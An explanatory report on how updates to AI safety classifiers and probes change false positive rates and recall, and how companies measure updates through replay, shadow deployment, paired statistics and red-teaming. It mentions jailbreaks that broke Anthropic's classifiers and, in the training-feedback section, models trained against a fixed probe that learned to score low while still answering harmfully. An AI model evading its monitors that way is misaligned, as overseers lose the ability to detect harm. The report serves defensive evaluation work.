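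The effect on the probe also depends on the purpose of the update. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B briefly on general instructions, after which the probe's false positive rate typically missed its target by a factor of about 1.6 across the model's layers. After the same number of steps on one set of safety data, the factor was about 10. Training a model to be safer may therefore change the probe's false positive rate more than an ordinary update does.

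An update can also affect some kinds of prompt much more than others. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the flag rate rose by about 17% on ordinary harmless prompts and more than doubled on harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

Part of the sensitivity is arithmetic, because the same shift in scores has a larger relative effect when the intended flag rate is lower. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve, and a model update raises them all by 0.3 standard deviations. A threshold that flagged 5.5% of them now flags 9.7%, one that flagged 1% now flags 2.1%, and one that flagged 0.05% now flags about 0.14%, nearly three times as many. Shire and Kim saw the same pattern. The false positive rate doubled in ten comparisons when they set the threshold to flag 1%, but in only five when they set it to flag 5%.

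Re-scoring a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and choosing a new threshold brought the false positive rate back to within about 2% of its target in all nine comparisons with reported results for this repair. The repair doesn't guarantee the old level of detection, however. After the Mistral base-to-chat update and the repair, recall was 35.1%, down from 39.6% before the update.

### How fragile probes really are

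Results conflict on how well probes still rank unsafe prompts above safe ones after the underlying model changes. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and ran them unchanged on two successors of each. The direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but AUC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Duan found much larger losses after fine-tuning.

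A likely reason is that the probes were applied at different positions. Duan's used the last position of a chat-formatted prompt, just before the answer begins, while Tsatsos and Shire and Kim averaged over several positions in the text. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes carry over well between a base model and its trained successor at positions inside the text, but less well where the answer forms. It tested probes for a text's authorship, not for harm, so this explanation is tentative. Duan also tested fixed layers, including some where probes worked poorly, whereas the other two studies selected layers where they worked well before the update.

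There is less disagreement about thresholds. In Tsatsos's experiment, the original probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The same probes, at the same threshold, flagged 38% to 68% on successor models trained to imitate a reasoning model.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *I Can't Believe it's Not Robust* that a drift of about 1 degree in a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each text, cut a toxicity classifier's AUC from 0.85 to 0.50. They simulated the drift with random noise rather than updating a model. Their formula also adds the noise separately to each of 896 numbers, which makes the total drift about 31 degrees, not 1. In Tsatsos's experiment, real retraining moved the activations for a prompt by roughly 16 to 38 degrees, and the probes still ranked prompts well. Random noise is probably a poor substitute for a real update,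 which tends to preserve much of the structure a probe needs.

The failing classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with high confidence, so watching for a drop in confidence is not a reliable way to detect failure.

None of these experiments tested a company's production system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* used a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 in its analysis and one on Sonnet 4.5 in its final system, so Anthropic appears to fit probes to particular models. The greater risk is probably a change that nobody thinks of as a new model, such as a short round of extra training. In three of Shire and Kim's comparisons, the text around the user's prompt, including a default system prompt, changed along with the weights, and they could not separate the two effects.

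Classifiers that apply a written policy depend on the language model that interprets it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared different models' labels for the same moderated posts. Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 agreed on most posts, but Gemini labelled some posts safe that Gemma had labelled as threats or intolerance. When a classifier's decisions change, outsiders often can't tell which part of the system changed. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) repeatedly sent the same Wikipedia texts to OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that developers can call from their own software, and got inconsistent decisions on 92 of them (2.95%). A new model, threshold or policy could have caused the inconsistencies.

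### What a wrong flag sets off

A wrong flag first affects the reply itself. When Anthropic's system scores a reply as the model writes it, one flag blocks the rest of it. Anthropic averages the probe's score over neighbouring tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes) so that a single odd word doesn't end a long answer.

Automated jobs run into the problem more often than people do, because they make many requests and may need all of them to succeed. If each request has probability p of a wrong flag, and the flags are independent, then:

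chance of at least one wrong flag in n requests = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a false positive rate of 0.05%, a programming agent that makes 200 requests has a 9.5% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. If an update triples the rate to 0.15%, the chance rises to 26%. In practice, flags will cluster in jobs whose subject resembles an attack, so most jobs will be flagged less often than this and some will fail every time they run.

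A refusal that stops the job is easy to notice. With fallback, the weaker model may do a few steps and the job may still finish, so the developer may find out only by checking which model answered. OpenAI records this in the request logs. A faulty result can then pass into other programs whose owners never dealt with the classifier.

*Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* uses the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that silently rely on a model's output. An account-enforcement program can become one if its engineers set a monthly limit on flags while the classifier's false positive rate is low, and nobody tells them when an update raises that rate.

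### How account-level action multiplies an error

When a company acts only on the flagged request, one wrong flag spoils one request. When it restricts the account, the flag also affects every request the user sends until the restriction ends:

requests affected = wrong restrictions × requests sent during each restriction

A developer who sends 50 requests a day and loses access for seven days loses 350 requests, even though the classifier may have judged all of them correctly. If the company checks accuracy by counting wrong flags, it will find very few errors and miss most of the harm.

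Companies usually wait for several flags before they act, which protects users while errors are rare but makes the system more sensitive to a bad update. Suppose an account loses access after three flags in 30 days. A harmless user who sends 50 requests a day makes 1,500 in that time. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, such users get an average of 0.75 wrong flags, and about 4% of them get three or more. If an update triples the rate, the average rises to 2.25 and about 39% of them lose access, nearly ten times as many as before.

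(The three-flag rule is invented, and the calculation again treats flags as independent. If they cluster, fewer users will be restricted after the update, but the same people will be restricted again and again.)

Shared accounts make this worse. If 100 employees each send 50 requests a day through one account, a false positive rate of 0.05% produces 2.5 wrong flags a day, so the company would reach the three-flag limit in just over a day. A limit for organisations has to account for how many requests they send.

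Looking at accounts is still useful because a single request often does not reveal its purpose, and attackers usually need many attempts. In Anthropic's tests of the two-stage system, people paid to break it made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious vulnerability. An attacker who has to try thousands of times will usually be flagged repeatedly, but a company that judged each request alone would let him continue until something worked.

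But a specialist with an unusual but legitimate job leaves a similar record. OpenAI's first cyber safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex included account-level checks, and affected users could regain access to the model by joining OpenAI's trusted access programme, where individuals could verify their identity. OpenAI said it planned to move to request-level checks in most cases, because joining the programme would not suit everyone. With that change, errors would multiply less, but persistent attackers would get more attempts.

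### Reviewers and the next version's training data

Human review can undo wrong restrictions, but only if reviewers keep up. For example, a team might be able to judge 500 cases a day and normally receive about that many. If a faulty update raises the number fifteenfold, as the change to Mistral 7B did for false positives, the team receives 7,500 cases a day and has a backlog of 21,000 after three days. Rolling back the update returns the daily intake to 500, which the team can just handle, so the backlog, where harmful cases wait alongside the mistakes, remains until the company adds staff or discards cases.

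Reviewers' decisions may also become training data, in which case a rushed judgment can affect the next version of the classifier. Another classifier's judgments can have the same effect. For its experiments with Sonnet 4, Anthropic trained the probe on probabilities that a different classifier had assigned to each exchange. This method makes it easy to label a lot of text, but it can pass on the labelling classifier's mistakes. Anthropic found that labels from its usual data pipeline led to similar performance, so there is no sign that the method made the probe worse overall.

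Selection of training data is harder to avoid. In the two-stage system, the probe alone scores about 94.5% of traffic. If a company built its next training set from the exchanges that the probe had escalated, the next version would have no examples of the attacks that the probe had missed.

User reports are one-sided in a different way. OpenAI asked Codex users to use a feedback command to report requests that were wrongly rerouted. Legitimate users have good reason to do this, but attackers have no reason to report that a harmful request got through. A company that retrained mainly on such reports would therefore tend to make its classifier more lenient. A company that treated every classifier flag as a confirmed case of harm would train the next version to repeat the old one's false positives, perhaps with more confidence.

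The feedback can also go through the model that the classifier protects. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) trained models to get low harm scores from a probe. When the probe stayed fixed, the models learned to score low while still giving harmful answers. Refitting the probe throughout training largely prevented this.

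## Why tests before release miss effects in production

Before releasing an update, a company can run the new version on a test set, a stored collection of requests with known correct answers. It can count the errors exactly, but the count applies only to that collection. Live requests come from different people and differ in their subjects, their lengths and how common each kind is.

### How the mix of requests sets the error rate

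A classifier has a different false positive rate for each kind of harmless request. The rate an operator sees is the average of these, weighted by how common each kind is:

overall false positive rate = sum over all kinds of (share of harmless traffic × false positive rate for that kind)

A classifier can wrongly flag some kinds of harmless requests far more often than others. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* tested several detectors of cyberattack requests, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to act as a classifier. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts but 14.09% of harmless security questions, such as how attackers got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. If harmless traffic were 1% security questions and 99% ordinary coding prompts, the overall rate would be 0.44%. With 5% security questions, it would be 0.99%. A test set with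 the wrong share of security questions will therefore give the wrong overall rate, even if every label is correct.

The rate of wrongly flagged questions varies even more between tests in chemistry. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Anthropic's method, tested a pair of classifiers that screened prompts and replies for help with chemical weapons. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

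| Content | Share flagged or refused |
|---|---|
| 5,000 random conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai | 0.38% |
| MMLU chemistry questions | 1.50% |
| 1,000 chemistry queries from real chatbot users | 3.4% |
| GPQA chemistry questions | 26.05% |

(The figures for real conversations and queries count only the refusals that the classifiers added to the model's own. The 0.38% amounts to about 19 conversations, so sampling error alone leaves the true figure anywhere between roughly 0.2% and 0.55%.)

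Sharma and colleagues suggest that the classifiers did not understand complex technical text well enough to judge it, and larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes in judging it. A company that tested only on MMLU would expect few problems for research chemists. If it tested only on GPQA, it would expect to block a quarter of all chemistry questions, far more than the 3.4% of real users' queries that were blocked.

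Recall also varies with the kind of request. The simplest probe in the Gemini tests averages its score over the whole prompt. It missed 13.69% of short attacks but 99.13% of attacks placed inside very long prompts full of program code, presumably because the harmless code diluted the average. A test set of short prompts would not have revealed this. Training one probe on long prompts cost Google 22 times as much as training on short ones. Google found probe designs that missed fewer than 5% of the long attacks after training only on short prompts, but it needed long test prompts to identify them.

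Test conditions can also differ from those of the live service. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on about 10,000 finished replies to jailbreak attempts, and the system blocked 96.70% of the attempts. But users of a live service see the text as the model writes it. When the researchers cut the blocked replies off at the point where the classifier would have stepped in, 117 already contained harmful information. Counting these, the system failed on about 4.5% of attempts, compared with 3.3% in the test on finished replies.

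### Thresholds set on public data

Anthropic has used WildChat, a public collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT, to set classifier thresholds. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes three systems calibrated to refuse about 0.1% of WildChat, and reports how much production traffic each refused in its first week of deployment.

| System | Model it protected | What Anthropic calibrated | Refused in production |
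|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | The classifier thresholds | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads replies with their prompts | Claude Opus 4 | The classifier threshold | 0.038% |
| An early two-stage system, without a probe | Claude Opus 4 | The second stage only | 0.036% |

All three refused less in production than the calibration target suggested, but the two-stage result is weak evidence of a gap between WildChat and production. The second stage could refuse only what the first had escalated, so the whole system would probably have refused less than 0.1% of WildChat too.

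The other two systems refused 27% and 62% less than the target. They protected different models in different weeks, so the difference between them may come from the replies the models wrote or from what users asked. Still, an engineer who relied on WildChat would have overestimated production refusals by factors of about 1.4 and 2.6.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* also gives two production refusal rates, 0.38% and 0.073%, for the older design with separate classifiers. It doesn't explain the gap, but its appendix shows that the rates belong to different systems. The 0.38% is the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues reported on the 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. Their classifiers protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet and covered only chemical weapons. The 0.073% comes from Anthropic's later rebuild of the design, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

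The gap is most likely due to the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues allowed their system to add up to 0.5 percentage points of refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations and to wrongly flag up to 5% of single-turn ones, while the rebuild had a target of 0.1%. The rates may also be in different units, since a conversation can contain several requests and so has more chances of a refusal.

The newest system flagged 0.05% of traffic in a shadow deployment (a run on real traffic in which nobody acts on the new decisions). That is 87% lower than the 2025 figure of 0.38% and about a third lower than the 0.073% figure, but higher than the early two-stage system's 0.036%. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* claims "dramatically reduced" refusal rates, which is accurate only in comparison with the 2025 figure.

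Thresholds set on prompts that people wrote for a dataset can flag too many harmless prompts from real users, which is the error that harms users more. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set the thresholds of five jailbreak detectors so that each flagged 5% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then tested the detectors with four small open-weight models on prompts from real users. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded that rate. One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts in ToxicChat, another collection from real users.

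The calibration set contained only 200 prompts, so chance could have pushed a rate up to about 9%, but most of the combinations exceeded that. A set of the same size drawn from ToxicChat gave MTK a lower false positive rate, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number of prompts.

A misleading false positive rate also makes recall look better than it is. With the Dolly threshold, a linear probe on Llama 2 caught 95.4% of attacks, averaged over twelve kinds, but it also flagged 19.8% of ToxicChat's harmless prompts, about four times the intended share. Resetting the threshold on ToxicChat to bring false positives down to about 5% cut recall to 70.5%. An operator who chose the probe for its 95% recall would have had to give up much of that recall in production to keep false positives near the intended rate.

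These are research detectors on small models, and a 5% false positive rate would be far too high for a chatbot. At a stricter limit of 1%, none of the detectors that read a model's internal states caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

### Why missed harm hardly shows

Once an update is live, the flag rate on real traffic is useful for detecting a rise in false positives but much less useful for detecting a fall in recall.

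Suppose that 1,000 of a service's 100 million daily requests are harmful, and an update lowers the classifier's recall from 95% to 85%. The classifier used to miss 50 harmful requests a day and now misses 150. It also flags 100 fewer requests a day, which lowers the flag rate by 0.0001 percentage points. If it flagged 50,000 requests a day before the update, it now flags 49,900. Chance alone typically moves a daily count of that size by more than 200, so the operator cannot detect the change in one day's figures.

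Operators of the same service would quickly notice if false positives tripled. Of the original 50,000 flags, 950 were correct and 49,050 were false positives. Tripling the false positives would raise the total to about 148,000 flags and the flag rate from 0.05% to 0.148%.

Checking a random sample of unflagged requests would not help much. After the update, about one unflagged request in 670,000 is harmful. A reviewer who judged 1,000 of them a day would need nearly two years, on average, to find a harmful one.

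Another option is to monitor the classifier's scores instead of its flags. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that raises an alarm when the distribution of recent scores differs from that of a reference sample. It detected 86.8% of the changes without a false alarm on matching unchanged data. But those changes mostly replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, a far bigger disturbance than 100 extra misses among 100 million requests. Leong also notes that the monitor detects a change in scores rather than a loss of accuracy. On mixed production traffic, its false alarms became 5.4 times as common unless it was recalibrated on representative data. The monitor is therefore vulnerable to the same mismatch between test data and live traffic as the classifier.

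A stored set of attacks is much better for measuring recall. If the set has 500 attacks, a fall in recall from 95% to 85% raises the misses from 25 to 75, which is too large a rise to be chance. But the set covers only the attacks somebody thought to include, and an average over them can hide a total failure on one kind. A small change in threshold can also determine whether a whole method of attack works. Tehabsim and colleagues found that MTK, running on Llama 2, caught 11.4% of one family of attacks at a threshold with a 5.4% false positive rate, and all of that family at a threshold with a 7.6% rate.

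### What user complaints reveal

Users know things the company doesn't, including why they wanted an answer. A complaint that describes a blocked request and its purpose may lead an engineer directly to a fault that no test covered. But complaints are much less reliable for measuring how much an update has harmed people.

Complaints reveal problems slowly. A user has to notice the refusal or fallback, rule out their own mistake and find somewhere to report it. The company then needs several similar reports before it sees a pattern.

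User reports also come disproportionately from people who are used to reporting faults. Suppose programmers report one wrong flag in 100 and other users report one in 10,000. Then 1,000 wrong flags on programmers will produce ten reports, and 50,000 on everyone else will produce five. A company that ranked problems by number of reports would start with the smaller one. The company also has to decide which reports to believe, since an attacker can claim that a correctly blocked request was harmless.

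A rise in complaints after an update is some evidence of new false positives. But attackers don't report the harmful help they receive, so an absence of complaints is almost no evidence about recall.

A failure in a safety system can last for months. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022) describes an internal report on a software fault that stopped Facebook's "downranking" from working properly. Downranking reduces how many people see posts that are close to breaking Facebook's rules, or that its automated systems suspect of breaking them. Facebook introduced the fault in 2019, but it had no noticeable effect until October 2021, when engineers saw a surge of misinformation in the News Feed.

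The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge subsided after a few weeks, then returned repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. Meanwhile, views of posts from repeat spreaders of misinformation rose by as much as 30%, and the system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media.

According to the internal report, up to half of all News Feed views were potentially at risk. Meta, Facebook's parent company, disputed the scale. Its spokesman told The Verge that the company had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, with small, temporary effects on its internal measurements. He also said, according to TechHQ, that the fault affected "only a very small number of views" because most posts are not eligible for downranking. The two accounts could both be accurate if the report's figure covers the views that the fault could have reached and Meta's covers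 only those it changed.

The fault was in ranking software and may have had nothing to do with a classifier, so it is weak evidence of how often classifier updates fail. But a faulty classifier update can be similarly hard to notice. A person who sees a misleading post can't know that Facebook meant to show it to fewer people. According to The Verge, Facebook's own engineers noticed the surge, and even they needed about five months to stop it. A test before release in 2019 would have had little chance of catching the fault, because it had no visible effect for two years.

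### Whether red-teaming fills the gap

Companies also pay people to attack their safeguards, which is known as red-teaming. Red-teamers look for the failures that users won't report, and they provide evidence about how attackers adapt to the defence, which stored test sets can't. They can also test the whole service. In Anthropic's first programme, one participant appeared to have broken the safeguards completely, but the cause was an implementation error that let up to 128 tokens of a reply through after the classifier had flagged it.

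However, red-teaming measures how hard a system is to break on a particular list of questions. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the list had eight, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of them with at least half the detail that an unprotected model gave. The results were:

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
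|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads replies with their prompts | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Early two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final two-stage system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

The trend is encouraging, but the counts are very small. If the final system had been no better than the oldest, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. This calculation treats the attempts as independent, which they are not, so the real uncertainty is larger. A testing programme of this size could easily miss a moderate loss of protection in an update.

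What testers find depends on their skill as well as their effort. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the early two-stage system, meaning a single method that got it to answer all the questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Red-teaming also doesn't measure false positives. A classifier that blocked every request would pass. The prototype in Anthropic's first programme withstood more than 3,000 estimated hours of attack, but it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Anthropic then built an improved version that refused about 1.74%, but nobody red-teamed it directly. The researchers tested it on a sample of prompts from the attacks on the prototype, and acknowledge that the results may not be fully representative because those attacks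 were not designed to defeat the improved version.

Every update replaces the version that past red-teaming tested. Repeating the red-teaming for each update would be slow. Red-teaming the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* took an estimated 1,736 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person. A company that needs to fix a vulnerability within days will probably retest the attack that prompted the update, along with a stored collection of older attacks.

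After a classifier is repaired to catch a reported attack, retesting only that attack can miss a drop in detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues tried a small version of such a repair on MTK, which compares each new prompt with stored examples of harmless and malicious ones. They replaced 200 of its 800 malicious examples with ones built like an attack it had been missing. With the model Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, so a retest of it alone would have suggested complete success, but average detection of the eleven other kinds fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With the model Mistral, detection fell both for the targeted attack, from 43.8% to 32.4%, and for the other kinds, from 47.2% to 9.5%. Replacing the same 200 examples with ordinary malicious prompts reduced detection of the other kinds much less, so most of the loss came from adding the attack-like examples rather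 than from removing the old ones.

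## Measuring an update before it takes effect

A company can avoid much of the mismatch between test sets and live traffic by comparing the two versions of a classifier on real requests before the new one takes effect. A sensible order for the work is:

1. Run both versions on stored requests from recent weeks.
2. Run the new version on live requests and record its decisions without acting on them.
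3. Collect the changed decisions, keeping newly flagged requests apart from newly released ones.
4. Have reviewers label a random sample from each side as harmful or harmless.
5. Count the changes separately for each user group, language and product.
6. Run both versions on a stored collection of known attacks.

### Replaying stored traffic

Engineers test the update on stored requests first because this can expose a major fault within hours without adding work to the live service. If a classifier reads only text, they can run it directly on the old requests and replies. A probe also needs the protected model's activations, so they have to rerun that model on the old conversations.

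The best evidence on how well replay predicts live behaviour comes from OpenAI, which used replay to test new models rather than classifiers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, and the researchers compared the rates with those they measured after release.

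Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall for 12 of the 13 kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that have caused trouble before, correctly predicted the direction for 7 of the 13.

Replay was less good at predicting the size of a rate. For GPT-5.4, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Replaying traffic through a classifier could go wrong in the same way, for instance if the test machine cuts off long conversations at a different point than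 the live service does.

Replay can also miss rare problems. With about 700,000 sampled replies, Williams and colleagues could reliably notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least 0.003% of replies. On a service with 100 million requests a day, a problem at that rate would produce about 3,000 cases a day.

### Running the new version in shadow

In a shadow deployment, the new version scores live requests, and the service records the new version's decisions but acts only on the old version's. Because the new version runs on the production machines, engineers also learn how much it slows the service down and how much it costs to run.

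Running both versions on the same requests also prevents a common mistake. A company that instead compares last month's flag rate with this month's may credit the update with a difference caused by a change in what people were asking. When Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour rates over time, the typical rate varied more during one model's deployment than it did between that model and the next, though changes to system prompts explain some of this.

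*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a shadow run of Anthropic's new two-stage system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system flagged 0.05% of queries and needed about an eighth of the computing power of the earlier two-stage design. A month is long enough to cover the difference between weekdays and weekends, though late December is probably not typical for schools and laboratories.

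The main text of *Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't report how many requests the new system classified differently from the safeguards in use at the time, so readers can't tell how many users would have received a different answer.

A shadow run only works if the service can stop acting on flags and still record them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an internal setting at Anthropic that turned off both blocking and the logging of flags for people who gave feedback on its models through outside vendors. About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated some 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. Nobody could find the flagged exchanges later without going back to the raw transcripts. If this had been a shadow run, the log would have been empty, and an engineer could have mistaken that for a clean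 result.

Before anyone looks at the data, a company should also decide what result would justify the update, because the people who built the new version usually want to release it. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) reports doing this on a small scale, with a program that checks an AI system's output for fabricated content. The program had to have no unfixed pattern of false positives, cost almost nothing on quiet days, and either catch a real problem or flag nothing. In its first shadow run, it wrongly flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources repeated. In enforcement, that error would have recurred every day. Wu fixed it, and the program then ran for 26 days without a flag.

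### Whether the difference could be chance

Suppose a shadow run covers 10 million requests. The old version flags 5,000 of them and the new one 5,400, and they have 3,000 flags in common. That leaves 2,400 newly flagged requests and 2,000 newly released ones. (The numbers are invented.)

If the update had no overall tendency to flag more or less, each changed decision would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. In n tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √n. The company can therefore calculate:

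test statistic = (newly flagged − newly released) ÷ √(newly flagged + newly released)

= 400 ÷ √4,400 ≈ 6.0

Chance alone produces a value above 2 or below -2 about one time in 20. It produces a value beyond 6 in either direction less than one time in a hundred million, so the rise in flags is almost certainly real.

This is McNemar's test, which Quinn McNemar introduced in 1947. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) recommends it for comparing two classifiers on the same items, following a 1998 study in which Dietterich preferred it to a test of the difference between two proportions.

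The company could instead run the old version on one sample of 10 million requests and the new version on another. With 5,000 flags in the first sample and 5,400 in the second, the statistic would be:

400 ÷ √(5,000 + 5,400) ≈ 3.9

The difference is still 400, but there is more noise. In the paired comparison, the 3,000 requests that both versions flag cancel out. In separate samples, the number of such requests varies by chance, which adds uncertainty on both sides. To reach 6.0, the company would need samples about 2.4 times as large.

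The advantage of pairing grows as the versions agree more often. If the new version kept all 5,000 old flags and added 400, the paired statistic would be 20, while the statistic for separate samples would still be 3.9.

A high value means only that the new version flags more requests. To compare errors, the company has to label the changed decisions, then apply the same formula to the number of requests that only the new version gets wrong and the number that only the old version gets wrong.

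These calculations also assume that the company looks at the result only once. If engineers check every morning and stop as soon as the statistic passes 2, they will get a "significant" result by chance far more than one time in 20. *Pay Only for Disagreement* offers a procedure whose error guarantee holds no matter when the operator stops. In the tests where the procedure needed any labels, it used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for an audit that labelled requests whether or not the versions disagreed.

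The same paper also describes a way to approve some updates without labels. If two versions disagree on a share ρ of requests, their error rates cannot differ by more than ρ, so the operator can accept the update when ρ is small enough. This works when all of a classifier's categories are fairly common, but it is nearly useless for a safety classifier, which flags very few requests. In the example, ρ is 0.044%, and a new version that never flagged anything would disagree with the old one on only 0.05% of requests. The company could count each missed harmful request as 1,000 errors, but that would also raise the limit on the difference 1,000-fold, so it would still need labels.

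### When many requests come from one account

Changed decisions can be related, although the coin-toss argument treats each one as separate. For example, an automated job may send the same instructions with 600 different files. If an update changes the decision on one of these requests, it will probably change it on all of them, so the 600 changes are closer to one toss than to 600.

One correction is to add up the changes for each account first. Write d for an account's newly flagged requests minus its newly released ones. Then:

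corrected statistic = sum of d ÷ √(sum of d²)

If every affected account has exactly one changed decision, each d is 1 or −1 and the result is the same as before. The table shows what happens to the example's 4,400 changed decisions when some accounts have more than one.

| How the changed decisions are spread | Sum of d² | Corrected statistic |
|---|---|---|
| One per account | 4,400 | 6.0 |
| Ten per account, all in the same direction | 44,000 | 1.9 |
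| 600 newly flagged on one account, one on every other | 363,800 | 0.7 |

If each account contributes ten of the changes, the evidence for a real rise is weak, and if one account contributes 600, there is none. Excluding that account leaves 1,800 newly flagged requests and 2,000 newly released ones, which gives a statistic of −3.2, so the update flags fewer requests from the other customers.

Another correction is the bootstrap. The analyst draws accounts at random from the data, allowing repeats, until the new set is as large as the original, and then calculates the result. Repeating this many times shows how much the result varies. Drawing whole accounts keeps each account's requests together.

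Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SIRF*, used the bootstrap to test a model that judges whole accounts for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese content platform. Their model caught 15.1 percentage points more of the risky accounts than a comparison model, with the thresholds set so that at least 95% of "risky" verdicts were correct. In 1,000 bootstrap repetitions on a test set of 1,000 accounts, the gain was mostly between 11.7 and 18.5 points. On a second test set, with about 200 accounts of each kind, it was only 1.4 points. The bootstrap shows how much a result depends on which accounts happened to be drawn, but not whether the test set had the right mix of accounts, and here the mix made a much bigger difference.

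### How much a clean sample rules out

Suppose reviewers label 300 randomly chosen newly released requests and find none harmful. If a share p of all such requests is harmful, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 1%.

When none of n labeled items is harmful, the upper limit on the harmful rate is about 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Leong uses a slightly more cautious formula. For a detector that raised no false alarms on 150 harmless queries, Leong gives an upper limit of 2.5%, compared with 2% under the rule of three.

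A limit of 1% may sound reassuring, but if the update releases 20,000 requests a day, up to 200 of them could be harmful. To bring the limit down to 10 a day, or 0.05%, reviewers would have to label 6,000 requests and find all of them harmless. The limits rise quickly if they do find something:

| Harmful items found | Limit per day with 300 labels | Limit per day with 6,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
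| 0 | 200 | 10 |
| 1 | 320 | 16 |
| 3 | 520 | 26 |

If the service receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and the old version caught 950, another 200 misses would reduce recall from 95% to 75%. Reviewers could therefore read 300 newly allowed requests, find nothing wrong, and approve an update that lets through five times as many harmful requests as before.

The newly flagged requests need fewer labels, because false positives are common among them. If 240 of 300 labelled requests are harmless, the true share is probably between 75% and 85%, which is precise enough for most decisions. Most of the reviewers' time is therefore better spent on the newly released requests.

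All this reading takes a lot of work. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* notes that live comparisons of two models often require people to label the disagreements, and gives this as a reason to train new versions that disagree less with the old ones.

### Estimating recall when harm is rare

Labeling the requests that the two versions decide differently shows whether recall went up or down, but not how high it is, because it leaves out the harmful requests that both versions miss. Random sampling of the requests that neither version flags finds almost none of these.

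A better method is to sample by score. The company divides requests into bands by classifier score, labels a much larger share of the high bands than of the low ones, and scales up the results to estimate the total for each band. If reviewers label one request in 25 from a band, each harmful request they find counts as 25. The table shows invented figures for a day with 100 million requests.

| Score | Requests | Labelled | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
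|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 50,000 | 2,000 | 38 | 950 |
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 4,000 | 4 | 100 |
| Lower | 99,850,000 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |

With 10,000 labels in all, reviewers find 42 harmful requests, and the estimate of recall is 950 ÷ 1,050, or about 90%. The estimate is still imprecise because reviewers find only four harmful requests in the band just below the threshold. That count is consistent with about 27 to 256 harmful requests in the whole band, which puts recall between 79% and 97%.

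The lowest band is a bigger problem. By the rule of three, finding no harmful requests in a sample of 4,000 is still consistent with almost 75,000 a day in that band, which would put recall at about 1%. That figure seems implausible, but only if we assume that a low score means a harmless request, and attackers disguise their requests to get low scores. The 90% is therefore safer to read as an optimistic estimate. A company can check it by choosing the sample with scores from a different kind of classifier, which is likely to miss different attacks.

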